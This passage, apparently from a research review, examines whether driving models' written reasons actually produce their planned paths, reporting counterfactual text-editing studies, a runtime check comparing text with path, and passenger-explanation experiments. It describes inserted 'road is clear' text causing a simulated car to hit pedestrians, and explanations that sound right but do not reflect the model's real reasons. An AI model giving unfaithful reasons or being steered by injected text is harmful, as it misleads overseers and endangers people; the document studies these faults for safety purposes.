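Some 2026 models avoid this delay by keeping their intermediate reasoning in a form other than text. OneVL uses six lists of numbers, four for visual information and two for language. Tang and colleagues report that it scored 88.84 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, while a version with written reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. OneVL was about a third faster without scoring lower, but both versions are far too slow for a moving car.

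Other models predict what the scene will look like. FSDrive generates a picture of the future scene before planning, so an engineer could check whether it shows the cyclist in the car's path. World-action models learn to predict changes in the scene together with the car's actions. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested two of them, DriveWAM and SimWAM, alongside the Alpamayo models. A realistic picture, like a convincing sentence, can include details that an engineer finds informative but the planner does not use.

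Tang and colleagues argue that developers should judge intermediate reasoning by its connection to the car's actions, whether or not people can read it. This is reasonable for improving the driving, but it leaves investigators without a readable record. Counterfactual tests still work on models with unreadable reasoning, since they need only edited images and the resulting paths. A developer could also train a decoder to turn the model's internal numbers into sentences, which would show what information the numbers contain but not which of it the planner used.

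## Whether the stated reasons produce the driving

A passenger who reads "braking for a cyclist" will assume that the car braked because of the cyclist. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) presents readable causal explanations as the distinguishing feature of its Alpamayo models. But Alpamayo's path generator uses the camera images as well as the text, so it might plan the same path whatever the text said. In 2026 several groups ran experiments to test whether the text affects the path.

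### Changing the text and changing the scene

Let $x$ be everything the model receives about the scene: the camera images, the car's recent motion and any instructions. The model writes a text $c$ and then plans a path $a$:

$$c\sim p(c\mid x),\qquad a\sim p(a\mid c,x).$$

Researchers can intervene at either step. In a text test, they keep $x$ the same, replace $c$ with a different text and let the model plan again. Suppose they change the Tokyo car's sentence about the cyclist to "keep speed because the road is clear". If the car still plans to brake, its braking did not depend on the sentence. In a scene test, they erase the cyclist from the images, as they would for a counterfactual explanation, and let the model write a new text and then plan. The new text should no longer mention a cyclist, and the car should no longer plan to brake for one.

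A scene test alone cannot show that the text affects the path, because both could respond to the images independently. A text test cannot show that the text is true, because a model that bases its path on its own sentence about a cyclist will do so even when there is no cyclist.

### Why the text test needs a paraphrase

A model may react to any change in wording, whatever the words mean. In *VLADriveBench*, researchers at Uber took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty simulated road. ORION's planned distance over the next three seconds fell at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The average reduction was still 0.43 metres when the researchers shuffled the words into nonsense, and it almost doubled to 0.85 metres when they replaced the text with the word "depicts" repeated over and over. The original text therefore affected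 ORION's path, but not through its meaning.

Manalu and colleagues designed their study, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, to separate these effects. For each scene $s$, they had a language model reword the driving model's text without changing its meaning. They then measured how far the path moved after a real edit $T$ and subtracted how far it moved after the paraphrase:

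$$\Delta_T(s)=D\bigl(a_T(s),a_{\text{self}}(s)\bigr)-D\bigl(a_{\text{paraphrase}}(s),a_{\text{self}}(s)\bigr).$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned from the model's own text, and $D$ is the displacement between two paths. Suppose changing "stop" to "keep speed" moves the path by 0.9 metres on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres. The change of meaning then accounts for 0.6 metres. If the paraphrase also moves the path by 0.9 metres, the result is zero, because the model responded to the wording and not the meaning.

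Every comparison used the same scene and the same random seed, so that random variation in Alpamayo's paths would not be mistaken for an effect.

### Five edits to four models

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. AutoVLA writes its path as a series of tokens that directly follow the text. The test scenes came from 799 samples in DriveLM and 349 events in NVIDIA's own driving dataset. The researchers edited each text in five ways:

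- deleting it;
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length;
- swapping in the decision from another scene;
- having a language model rewrite the decision as a mistaken one, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left";
- negating the decision with a fixed template.

The table gives the average displacement in metres, after subtracting the effect of the paraphrase. The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

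| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Mistaken | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

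Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Inserting a mistaken decision into the text moved ORION's path slightly less than paraphrasing it did. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both datasets, so the choice of scenes is unlikely to be the cause.

In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, all three changes of meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more, while deleting the text moved it hardly more than rewording did. Contradictory text can evidently change the model's path, but it usually produces nearly the same path without any text. One would expect this if the model's own text mostly repeats a decision that the path generator could have made from the images.

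The largest of these effects was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras, which Manalu and colleagues take as a sign of weak coupling. That percentage is hard to interpret because how far the path should move depends on the edit. If the edit changes the text from passing half a metre left of the lane's centre to passing half a metre right, following the new text fully moves the path by at most one metre, or 30% of the blanking effect. But if "keep speed" becomes "stop", the end of the path should move by tens of metres. At 10 metres per second, a car that keeps its speed covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, and one that brakes evenly to a stop over four seconds covers 20. An average over both kinds of edit therefore cannot show how fully the model followed the new text. Comparing each path with the one that the new text called for would help.

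Displacement also has no direction, so a large value does not prove that the path moved the way the text said.

### Erasing the object that the text names

For the scene test, Manalu and colleagues erased objects cited in the models' stated reasons, such as a stopped truck, along with shadows and reflections that might have revealed the objects. They erased 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They left ORION out of this test.

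None of the new texts treated the erased object as still present. That is reassuring, but a model that only captions images would also pass this test. The new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often the path and text disagreed.

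Testing only the objects named in the text also misses the opposite error, where an object affects the path but the text doesn't mention it. Removing each object in turn, as Panda and colleagues did with Alpamayo 1, can reveal these omissions.

### Left, right and the end of the path

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited texts with their accompanying paths. They selected scenes in which the text described a move to the left or right, then checked which side the path ended on.

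| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Gap between median "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 scenes | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 66 of 74 | – |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

By this measure, Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction predicted its path no better than chance. But the endpoint is a poor guide to small movements within a lane. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a bin. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the lane bent right. Within the lane, the car moved left as stated, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

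Bends cannot explain the whole result. Over many scenes they should roughly cancel out, so a gap between the "left" and "right" paths should remain, unless bends tend to go with one stated direction. A nudge would leave no gap if the car returned to the middle of its lane before the path ended. Many of Alpamayo 1.5's texts may describe such nudges, since they included a direction in 155 scenes on the same dataset, compared with 74 for AutoVLA's. AutoVLA's gap of 7 metres on DriveLM is about two lane widths, which suggests that its texts mostly described turns.

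People who can see the lane are better judges of whether a text matches the driving than the endpoint measure is. Yu and colleagues had annotators compare 100 texts from Alpamayo 1.5 with the accompanying paths, including changes of speed, and 74 matched. This 74% is not directly comparable with 71 of 155, because the researchers had chosen the scenes for variety and had already excluded texts that misdescribed the scene. The result still suggests that the endpoint measure exaggerates the mismatch.

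AutoVLA's high agreement between text and path has a different weakness as evidence that the text determines the path. The path usually matches the stated decision, but replacing that decision with one from another scene hardly changes the path. The text and path probably agree because both are based on the same images and driving instructions.

### Obstacles that exist only in the text

*VLADriveBench* also measures whether a text shortens or lengthens the planned distance, which displacement does not show. The Uber researchers drove Alpamayo 1.5 along an empty simulated street and inserted texts about obstacles that were not there. A text about a pedestrian shortened the distance planned over two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about a car by 0.39 metres. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Reinserting the model's own text did not change it.

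These effects are small in a single plan, but a car replans many times a second. With the text about a car inserted at every step, Alpamayo 1.5 had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds. The text about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres.

The researchers then placed real obstacles in the simulated road and added text saying the road was clear. Without this text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane. The text could override the images when the obstacle was small or off to one side, but not when it took up most of the view.

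Alpamayo was trained on real video, and the simulator's images probably weakened its perception, so the researchers treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits. They expect the effects to go in the same direction on real images, and the results of Manalu and colleagues are consistent with that.

A model whose text controls its driving gives more faithful explanations, but an error in the text can then cause a crash. ORION avoids that danger because the meaning of its text does not affect its path. Its texts would also make poor instructions, because about 60–72% of those written on the approach to a pedestrian in its lane mentioned absent objects, and 14% of a sample checked by hand contradicted themselves. Yet ORION's stated changes of speed agreed with its driving at least 74% of the time in every type of scene. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13%, partly because its text was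 still an instruction to brake when the car had already slowed to a crawl. Agreement alone would therefore make ORION's explanations look more faithful than Alpamayo 1.5's, when they are less so.

### Active, dormant and distractor objects

A reason can also fail by naming something visible that has no bearing on the decision. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, sort the objects in a scene by their effect on the car. Let $S$ be the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading, $G$ the actual scene, and $G^{-X}$ the same scene with object $X$ absent for the previous two seconds. The object is active if removing it would have changed the car's behaviour:

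$$\text{active}(X)\iff S(G)\neq S(G^{-X}).$$

An object is dormant if it is not active now but could become active through one physically possible change within half a second. A distractor is neither active nor dormant. For example, when a car drives through a green light, the light is active. A pedestrian waiting at the crossing is dormant, since one step into the road could make the pedestrian active, and a parked car on the far shoulder is a distractor.

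Nobody can rerun a recorded drive with a pedestrian removed, so these labels are judgements. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed them for scenes from Boston and Singapore, and people corrected labels in 46% of the scenes. Nine in ten of those corrections changed an object's category, most often from a cause to a distractor. In a later check of 365 finished questions, a person disagreed with three of the answers.

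The benchmark has 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Chembu and colleagues gave them to ten driving models and three general VLMs. Guessing would score 45.8%. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general VLM from NVIDIA, scored highest at 70.6%, and the best driving model scored 69.3%. Four models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo 1.5, which scored 36.9%.

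The researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, so scores below chance can come from the format of an answer as well as from poor understanding. ORION scored 68.7% on yes-or-no questions but zero on multiple-choice questions, apparently because its answers were unreadable. Two language models graded the written reasoning. Every driving model and general VLM did worst at explaining the conditions under which an object would matter.

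Across the 13 models, scores on the questions were almost unrelated to the accuracy of the paths, with a correlation of −0.1 between score and path error. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. Good answers are therefore weak evidence of good driving. With so few models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also cannot show whether any one model's text influences its path.

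Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan for imagined changes, such as the light being red, and supplied 1,000 reference paths for these questions. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. However, only the prompt described the change, while the images still showed the original scene, so it may have been sensible to plan from the images. Erasing or repainting the object, as in a scene test, avoids this conflict.

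### Why the studies disagree about Alpamayo 1.5

Chembu and colleagues also tested whether text changes Alpamayo 1.5's path, and found no effect. In a scene where the car accelerates through a green light, they inserted five texts calling for caution, emergency braking, aggressive acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The paths stayed close together. Three studies of the same released model thus have different results.

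| | Manalu and colleagues | *VLADriveBench* | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 recorded events | Two simulated routes | One recorded scene |
| Images | In NVIDIA's format | Simulated | From nuScenes, two frames per second |
| Inserted text | The model's own, with the decision changed | New texts about obstacles or speed | Five new texts calling for different manoeuvres |
| Measure | Displacement beyond a paraphrase | Change in forward distance | Visible spread of plotted paths |
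| Effect | Up to 0.64 m | Up to 0.39 m at two seconds | None |

The clearest difference is the number of scenes. Chembu and colleagues used one scene, which is enough to show that text sometimes has no effect. They limit their main conclusion to that scene, but in their appendix they conclude that the path generator never uses the text, which a single scene cannot establish.

The measure may also have hidden an effect, because a change of 0.4 metres is hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long, though it is easy to detect in an average over hundreds of plans. The scene may have hidden an effect too, since a clear road under a green light gives the model strong visual evidence, and *VLADriveBench* found that such evidence can outweigh the text.

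The low frame rate of the camera input is unlikely to explain the missing effect. The model received two frames per second, but NVIDIA's model card specifies ten, and NVIDIA says it tested Alpamayo 1.5 only in that setting. At two frames per second, traffic appears to move five times as far between frames. Such unfamiliar input should make the model rely more on the text, as the Uber researchers argue about their simulator.

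The inserted text had no effect even when Chembu and colleagues hid both the images and the car's past motion. This is puzzling, because a path generator that uses text at all should respond to "turn left" when it has no other input. The text may never have reached the generator, and the experiment can't rule this out because it includes no case in which text changed Alpamayo 1.5's path. The other two studies did change the same model's path by inserting text, so they are better evidence on whether text affects its driving. Alpamayo 1.5's text has some influence on its driving, and how much depends on what the cameras show.

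### What changed between Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5

Manalu and colleagues and the Uber researchers both found that text influenced Alpamayo 1.5 more than Alpamayo-R1. In the simulator, the effects on R1 were three to five times weaker. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because it rewarded Alpamayo 1.5 for agreement between text and path. Manalu and colleagues write that the two models differ only in this final training, and that R1 learned by imitation alone.

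NVIDIA's documents support part of this account. The model card confirms that the company trained version 1.5 with reinforcement learning, and NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* attributes improvements in reasoning quality and alignment to that training. But the card also says version 1.5 is built on a newer language model, Cosmos-Reason2, and *VLADriveBench* reports that it was trained on more data. Any of these changes could have strengthened the effect of the text. The card does not cover R1's training, and NVIDIA's original paper on R1 describes a stage of reinforcement learning, so the claim that the released version had none depends on the outside researchers' accounts.

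Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason-2 on Chembu and colleagues' questions. They suggest that the same reward, by favoring agreement with ordinary driving, discouraged correct reasoning about unusual situations. They present this as a hypothesis based on three models, and they did not retrain a model with a different reward. The card confirms that the two models are related and that NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, but it does not state whether NVIDIA kept the reward described in the R1 paper for version 1.5. According to the card, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 74.2 on LingoQA, another test of questions about driving, so the type of question may account for part of its low score on Chembu and colleagues' test.

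NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning to train the larger Alpamayo 2 Super, which none of these studies tested.

### Rewarding text that agrees with itself

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried to train a more faithful model in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They first compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The paths often improved while the text stayed the same or got worse, so training for better paths does not reliably improve the reasons.

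Their definition of faithfulness is strict. They divide a text into three steps: a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a decision ($z_3$). Let $o$ be what the model observes and $a$ its path. If researchers overwrite step $k$ with a new statement $z'_k$, a faithful model with $K$ steps must satisfy

$$p\bigl(a\mid do(z_k=z'_k),o,z_{<k}\bigr)=\mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:K}\sim p(\cdot\mid z'_k)}\bigl[p(a\mid z_K)\bigr].$$

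The symbol $do$ means that the researchers impose the statement instead of letting the model write it. On the right-hand side, the model continues from the new statement and plans its path from the final decision alone. The observation $o$ does not appear there, so the images can affect the path only through the words.

Alpamayo cannot meet this definition, because its path generator also uses the images. A practical car probably should not meet it either. "Nudge left" does not give a kerb's position to the nearest decimetre, so a generator without the images could not plan a path around the kerb. A more realistic aim is for the text to determine what the car does while the images determine its exact path.

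Checking the strict definition during training would require constant intervention, so Foutter and colleagues use a simpler condition. They compare five pairs: the scene with its description, the description with the justification, the justification with the decision, the decision with the path, and the justification with the path. If $R(u,v)$ is 1 when a pair $(u,v)$ is consistent and 0 when it is not, the consistency of the whole answer $\tau$ is

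$$F(\tau)=\prod_{(u,v)\in C}R(u,v),$$

where $C$ is the set of five pairs. A single inconsistency makes the product zero. If each pair were consistent 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of answers would pass.

Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency is necessary for faithfulness. In a faithful model, each step depends only on the step before it, so everything in a later step must be traceable to an earlier one. If the checks are perfect, every pair passes and the product is 1. Consistency is not sufficient, however, because a model could plan its path from the images alone and then write a text to match. All five pairs would be consistent even though the text had no influence on the path.

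The proof relies on treating "traceable to" and "consistent with" as the same thing, but a path can be traceable to the text without being consistent with it. If a planner always accelerated when the text was "stop", the text would completely control the path, yet the path would contradict it. The result holds for planners that follow the ordinary meaning of the text. Developers want planners to do this, but they have to check that they do.

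To turn the condition into a reward, the researchers trained a critic called Pinocchio to estimate the probability that each pair is consistent. The labels came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87–95% of examples. The critic's balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent pairs equal weight, was 87%. The researchers then rewarded the driving model more for accurate paths and for pairs the critic rated as more likely to be consistent.

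They trained the model on American recordings and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | Average path error | All five pairs consistent | Path matches justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward from Pinocchio and path accuracy | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

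Pinocchio gave the most consistent answers, but its path error was about 15 centimetres higher. On new American scenes, its path error was 3.86 metres and its consistency was 64.8%. Consistency was therefore only a few points lower in Germany, although the German and American scenes may differ in difficulty. Gemini also judged these results, so they partly measure how well the model learned Gemini's standard for consistency.

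To test rare events, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards to 66 German scenes, including fires, falling cyclists and vehicles on the wrong side of the road. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only two scenes.

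When the path and the text are scored separately, the Pinocchio model's path responded properly in 31.8% of scenes, about twice Alpamayo 1.5's rate of 15.4%. The Pinocchio model's text responded properly in only 18.2%. In at least nine scenes, therefore, the car reacted to a hazard that its text had not dealt with, so the text cannot have produced the reaction.

### Checking the text against the path during a drive

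A car can also compare its text with its path before acting on either. Yu and colleagues tested this on 150 pairs of texts and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. A text is useful for this only if it describes the scene correctly, proposes something safe and makes sense. A third of the texts failed, mostly by misdescribing the scene. Of the 75 texts about keeping to a lane, 61 were reliable, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes were.

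Among the 100 reliable texts, annotators found 26 that did not match the path. Yu and colleagues then tried to detect these mismatches automatically. A simple program that matched phrases to movements caught 9 of the 26 and raised 13 false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5, given the text and the path's coordinates, caught 18 with 15 false alarms. When it also received the path's position relative to the lane, it caught 21 with 4 false alarms, because it no longer misclassified bends in the road as swerves.

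Mismatches were a useful warning of danger. Annotators judged 27% of the mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. The lane-aware check flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, while a monitor based on the distance to other road users flagged four. The check also raised 18 to 38 false alarms on the 91 safe paths, depending on which model acted as judge. The rates are uncertain because only nine paths were unsafe.

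Speed is also an obstacle, because Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds to check one plan, by which time the car would have made about 37 more. Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities without writing any text, took 0.10 seconds but raised 22 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. Raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row made alarms more reliable but caught fewer mismatches.

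In the Tokyo example, the check would raise an alarm if the car generated the text "braking for a cyclist" but planned to continue at speed. It would not raise one a few seconds earlier, when the car might have generated "keep speed because the junction is clear" and kept its speed, because the text would have matched the path even though both missed the stop sign. Yu and colleagues avoided such cases by having people exclude unreliable texts beforehand, which is not possible while a car is driving.

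### Giving a model human reasons

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's decision responds to reasons that people supply. This matters for "meaningful human control", the idea that an automated system should respond to the considerations people would use to justify its decision.

In the test scene, a car is behind a slow cyclist on a road where a double solid line forbids overtaking. Most experts consulted in earlier research recommended overtaking anyway when the opposite lane was clear. The researchers gave three versions of GPT-4.1 a still image and a written description of the scene, then asked whether the car should overtake or stay behind. Some prompts also listed 13 kinds of human reason, such as safety, legality, comfort and fairness, with instructions to put physical safety first. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times because the answers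 varied.

The models chose the experts' option significantly more often when the prompt included the reasons. The researchers also varied the time before an oncoming car would arrive, the presence of a vehicle behind, and the time already spent following the cyclist. Some of these changes affected the models' decisions more than others.

The design favours a positive result because, before the main tests, the researchers chose the model and prompt style that most often agreed with the experts when the reasons were present. The experts' preference is also a debatable standard, since it means breaking a traffic rule. The models chose between two written options, so the test does not show whether a path generator would have carried out the choice. Researchers could test this on a complete driving system by inserting a written decision to stay behind the cyclist and checking whether the planned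 path still crosses the line.

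## What helps a passenger understand a decision

Researchers can test a model's reasons by editing its text or erasing objects from its images, but a passenger can't. To understand why the car braked hard, the passenger in the Tokyo example has only the view from the window, the screen and any message the car plays.

### What a rider may want to know

After a fright, some passengers mainly want reassurance that the danger has passed. Others want to predict what the car will do next, or to know whether they should ask the supervisor to take over or end the ride. A passenger who was hurt may want the details needed for a complaint, including the time, the place and what went wrong.

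*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) found all of these needs among people who had used driverless taxis in China. The researchers interviewed 18 users and took 22 rides themselves. Interviewees wanted to know why a car had stopped and how many minutes it would wait, and some wanted a warmer tone. One could not find an emergency button, and another worried that a passenger might be held responsible for a crash.

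One message rarely meets all of a passenger's needs. For example, "Everything is under control" may calm a passenger but doesn't help them decide whether to get out.

### Why more trust is not always better

Explanations should aim for calibrated trust, which means that a rider's confidence matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. This is a better aim than simply raising trust, which is what many studies measure. Suppose a car handles 99.9% of ordinary junctions safely, but only 90% of junctions with a sign it has not learned. A rider who expects 99.9% at both trusts the car too much at the second kind, and a good explanation there would lower that trust. A rider who expects 90% everywhere would turn down many safe rides.

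Specific, correct information can help the rider tell the two kinds of junction apart, but a soothing tone does not, because it can raise confidence at both.

### "Car is braking" and "obstacle ahead"

An early experiment, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), compared messages about what a car is doing with messages about why. In a driving simulator, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course, and the car braked automatically for sudden hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. One group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard a sentence that combined the two, and a fourth heard no message.

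Students who heard the reason, alone or in the combined message, rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable, with an average score of 24.3 compared with 21.4 for the others. Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the combined message. If the groups were equal in size, that is a large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. The messages had no significant effect on the other five measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs.

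Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. This matters little to a robotaxi passenger, who does not steer, but the drivers' preference for hearing a reason is more relevant. The researchers also report that the combined message made drivers feel worst, but their published averages show the opposite, so that result is hard to use.

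### When people want an explanation

Passengers want explanations for only some of what a car does. In *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), 18 people, mostly students, watched 38 short dashcam clips of real driving, imagined riding in each car, and rated how much they needed an explanation from 1 to 10. The average rating for each clip ranged from 2.27 to 8.22.

Near-crashes correlated most strongly with the need for an explanation, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings. People disagreed widely about the same clip, and aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than cautious ones. The correlation for stop signs was almost zero, at 0.01, so people may not need to hear why a car stopped at one. But the researchers had removed clips in which drivers broke traffic rules, so passengers may still want to know why a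 car failed to stop, as in the Tokyo event.

Shen and colleagues also asked participants to rank four wordings, with or without a reason and in the first or third person. The rankings differed significantly in only 16 of the 38 scenes, and those scenes had nothing obvious in common. The study therefore found no wording that people generally preferred.

The timing of an explanation also matters. In DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan reports that explanations raised trust only when people received them before the car acted. A car can explain a planned detour in advance, but often can't do so for an emergency stop.

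*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested whether a car should stay silent at some events. The 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, rode as passengers in virtual reality while watching the road or using a phone. Under one policy, the car played a message immediately at each of six events. Under the other, it played the message immediately for an approaching emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds for two events and stayed silent for three. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7 after each event.

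| Rating | Message at every event | Selective messages |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Interrupting | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Useful | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |

Selective messages interrupted people much less but were also less useful, because the car gave no message for some events. When it yielded to a pedestrian without a message, usefulness fell from 4.71 to 2.39, even though participants were watching the road. One participant said that hearing a message "confirms that the car noticed the event too". Delaying a message did not significantly reduce its usefulness.

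The average effect on trust was almost exactly zero, although the study could have missed a difference of up to about half a point. However, participants who already trusted automated cars tended to rate the selective policy higher (prior trust had a correlation of 0.79 with ratings of its appropriateness), while less trusting participants tended to prefer regular messages. A rider could choose between the two policies in the app.

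Participants found the emergency-vehicle message significantly more interrupting under the selective policy (2.46) than under the other (1.90), although the message was identical in both. The rest of the ride evidently affected how they judged each message, so small differences in this study should be interpreted with caution.

### Vague and specific messages

A specific message lets passengers compare what the car perceives with what they see through the window. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when passengers find mistakes this way. They gave 39 people three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each. The car always drove safely and obeyed the rules, so only the messages differed.

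On one ride the messages were vague. They used "vehicle" for every cyclist, motorcycle and car, and "traffic sign" for a traffic light, without giving its colour. On the other two rides the messages were specific, but some contained errors, such as describing a pedestrian as a cyclist. On one of these rides 1 of the 22 messages contained an error, and on the other 12 of the 24 did. The ratings run from 1 to 7.

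| Messages | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, about 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Frequent errors made people significantly more anxious than the vague or mostly correct rides did. They also made people want to take over significantly more than the vague ride did, but not significantly more than the mostly correct one. Omeiza and colleagues had expected vague messages to make people feel safer, but found no significant evidence that they did. The paper's abstract suggests that vague messages made people feel less safe, but the tests do not support that either. The researchers found no link between anxiety and where people looked.

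An earlier virtual-reality study, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), found that specific explanations made passengers feel safer but also made them want to take over the driving more.

Vague messages left passengers about as calm as specific messages that were nearly always right. A company that wanted only calm passengers could therefore keep its messages vague, which would hide a car's poor perception. Passengers would not know, for example, whether the car could recognise a red light.

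### When the explanation is visibly wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested how errors in a car's explanations affect passengers, using 232 participants in the United States. Participants watched simulated videos of 10 to 30 seconds, each in three versions with the same lawful driving but different explanations. In a typical scene, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The third also gave the wrong action, "merging right", while the car was slowing down. Except for the percentages, the ratings run from 0 to 10.

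| Rating | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Confidence in the driving fell by almost 1.5 points when only the reason was wrong. It fell further if the wrongly described action would have caused a crash. Each participant saw all three versions of a scene, which probably made the errors easier to notice than they would be on a single ride.

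Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people marked down driving that had not changed. But the reaction can be reasonable, because a wrong message may be a sign of poor perception. Suppose a rider thinks there is a 10% chance that a car has poor perception. Using the error rates from the virtual-reality rides, a car with poor perception gives a wrong message half the time and a car with good perception gives one 5% of the time. After a single wrong message, Bayes' rule gives

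$$P(\text{poor}\mid\text{wrong message})=\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.05}\approx 53\%.$$

This reasoning works only if the message and the driving rely on the same perception. If a separate model writes the message, a mistake in the message may reveal nothing about the driving. The passenger cannot tell which design the car uses.

### When the explanation is convincing but unfaithful

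Errors in an explanation are more worrying when a passenger can't detect them. A message may name a cyclist in plain view as the reason for braking, even though something else made the car brake. A passenger who checks the street will see the cyclist, so the message will seem correct. Tests on driving models have shown that such unfaithful explanations are possible.

None of the experiments above tested this directly. The researchers chose the correct explanation based on what was in the scene, so an explanation counted as "accurate" if it seemed plausible to an observer, whether or not it gave the software's actual reason. The results show that visible errors lower trust, but not that trust falls when a false reason sounds right.

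Indirect evidence suggests that poor explanations would not reduce passengers' trust. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but carry no information, had benefits similar to real ones. In their own study, vague messages also kept people calm.

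A direct test would give two groups the same drives, but one group would receive faithful reasons and the other equally fluent reasons that had not produced the driving. Researchers would then measure how well each group predicted the car's next mistake. If both groups trusted the car equally but only the first predicted its mistakes, the unfaithful reasons would have produced misplaced trust.

### Short sentences, and messages only when the car departs from a request

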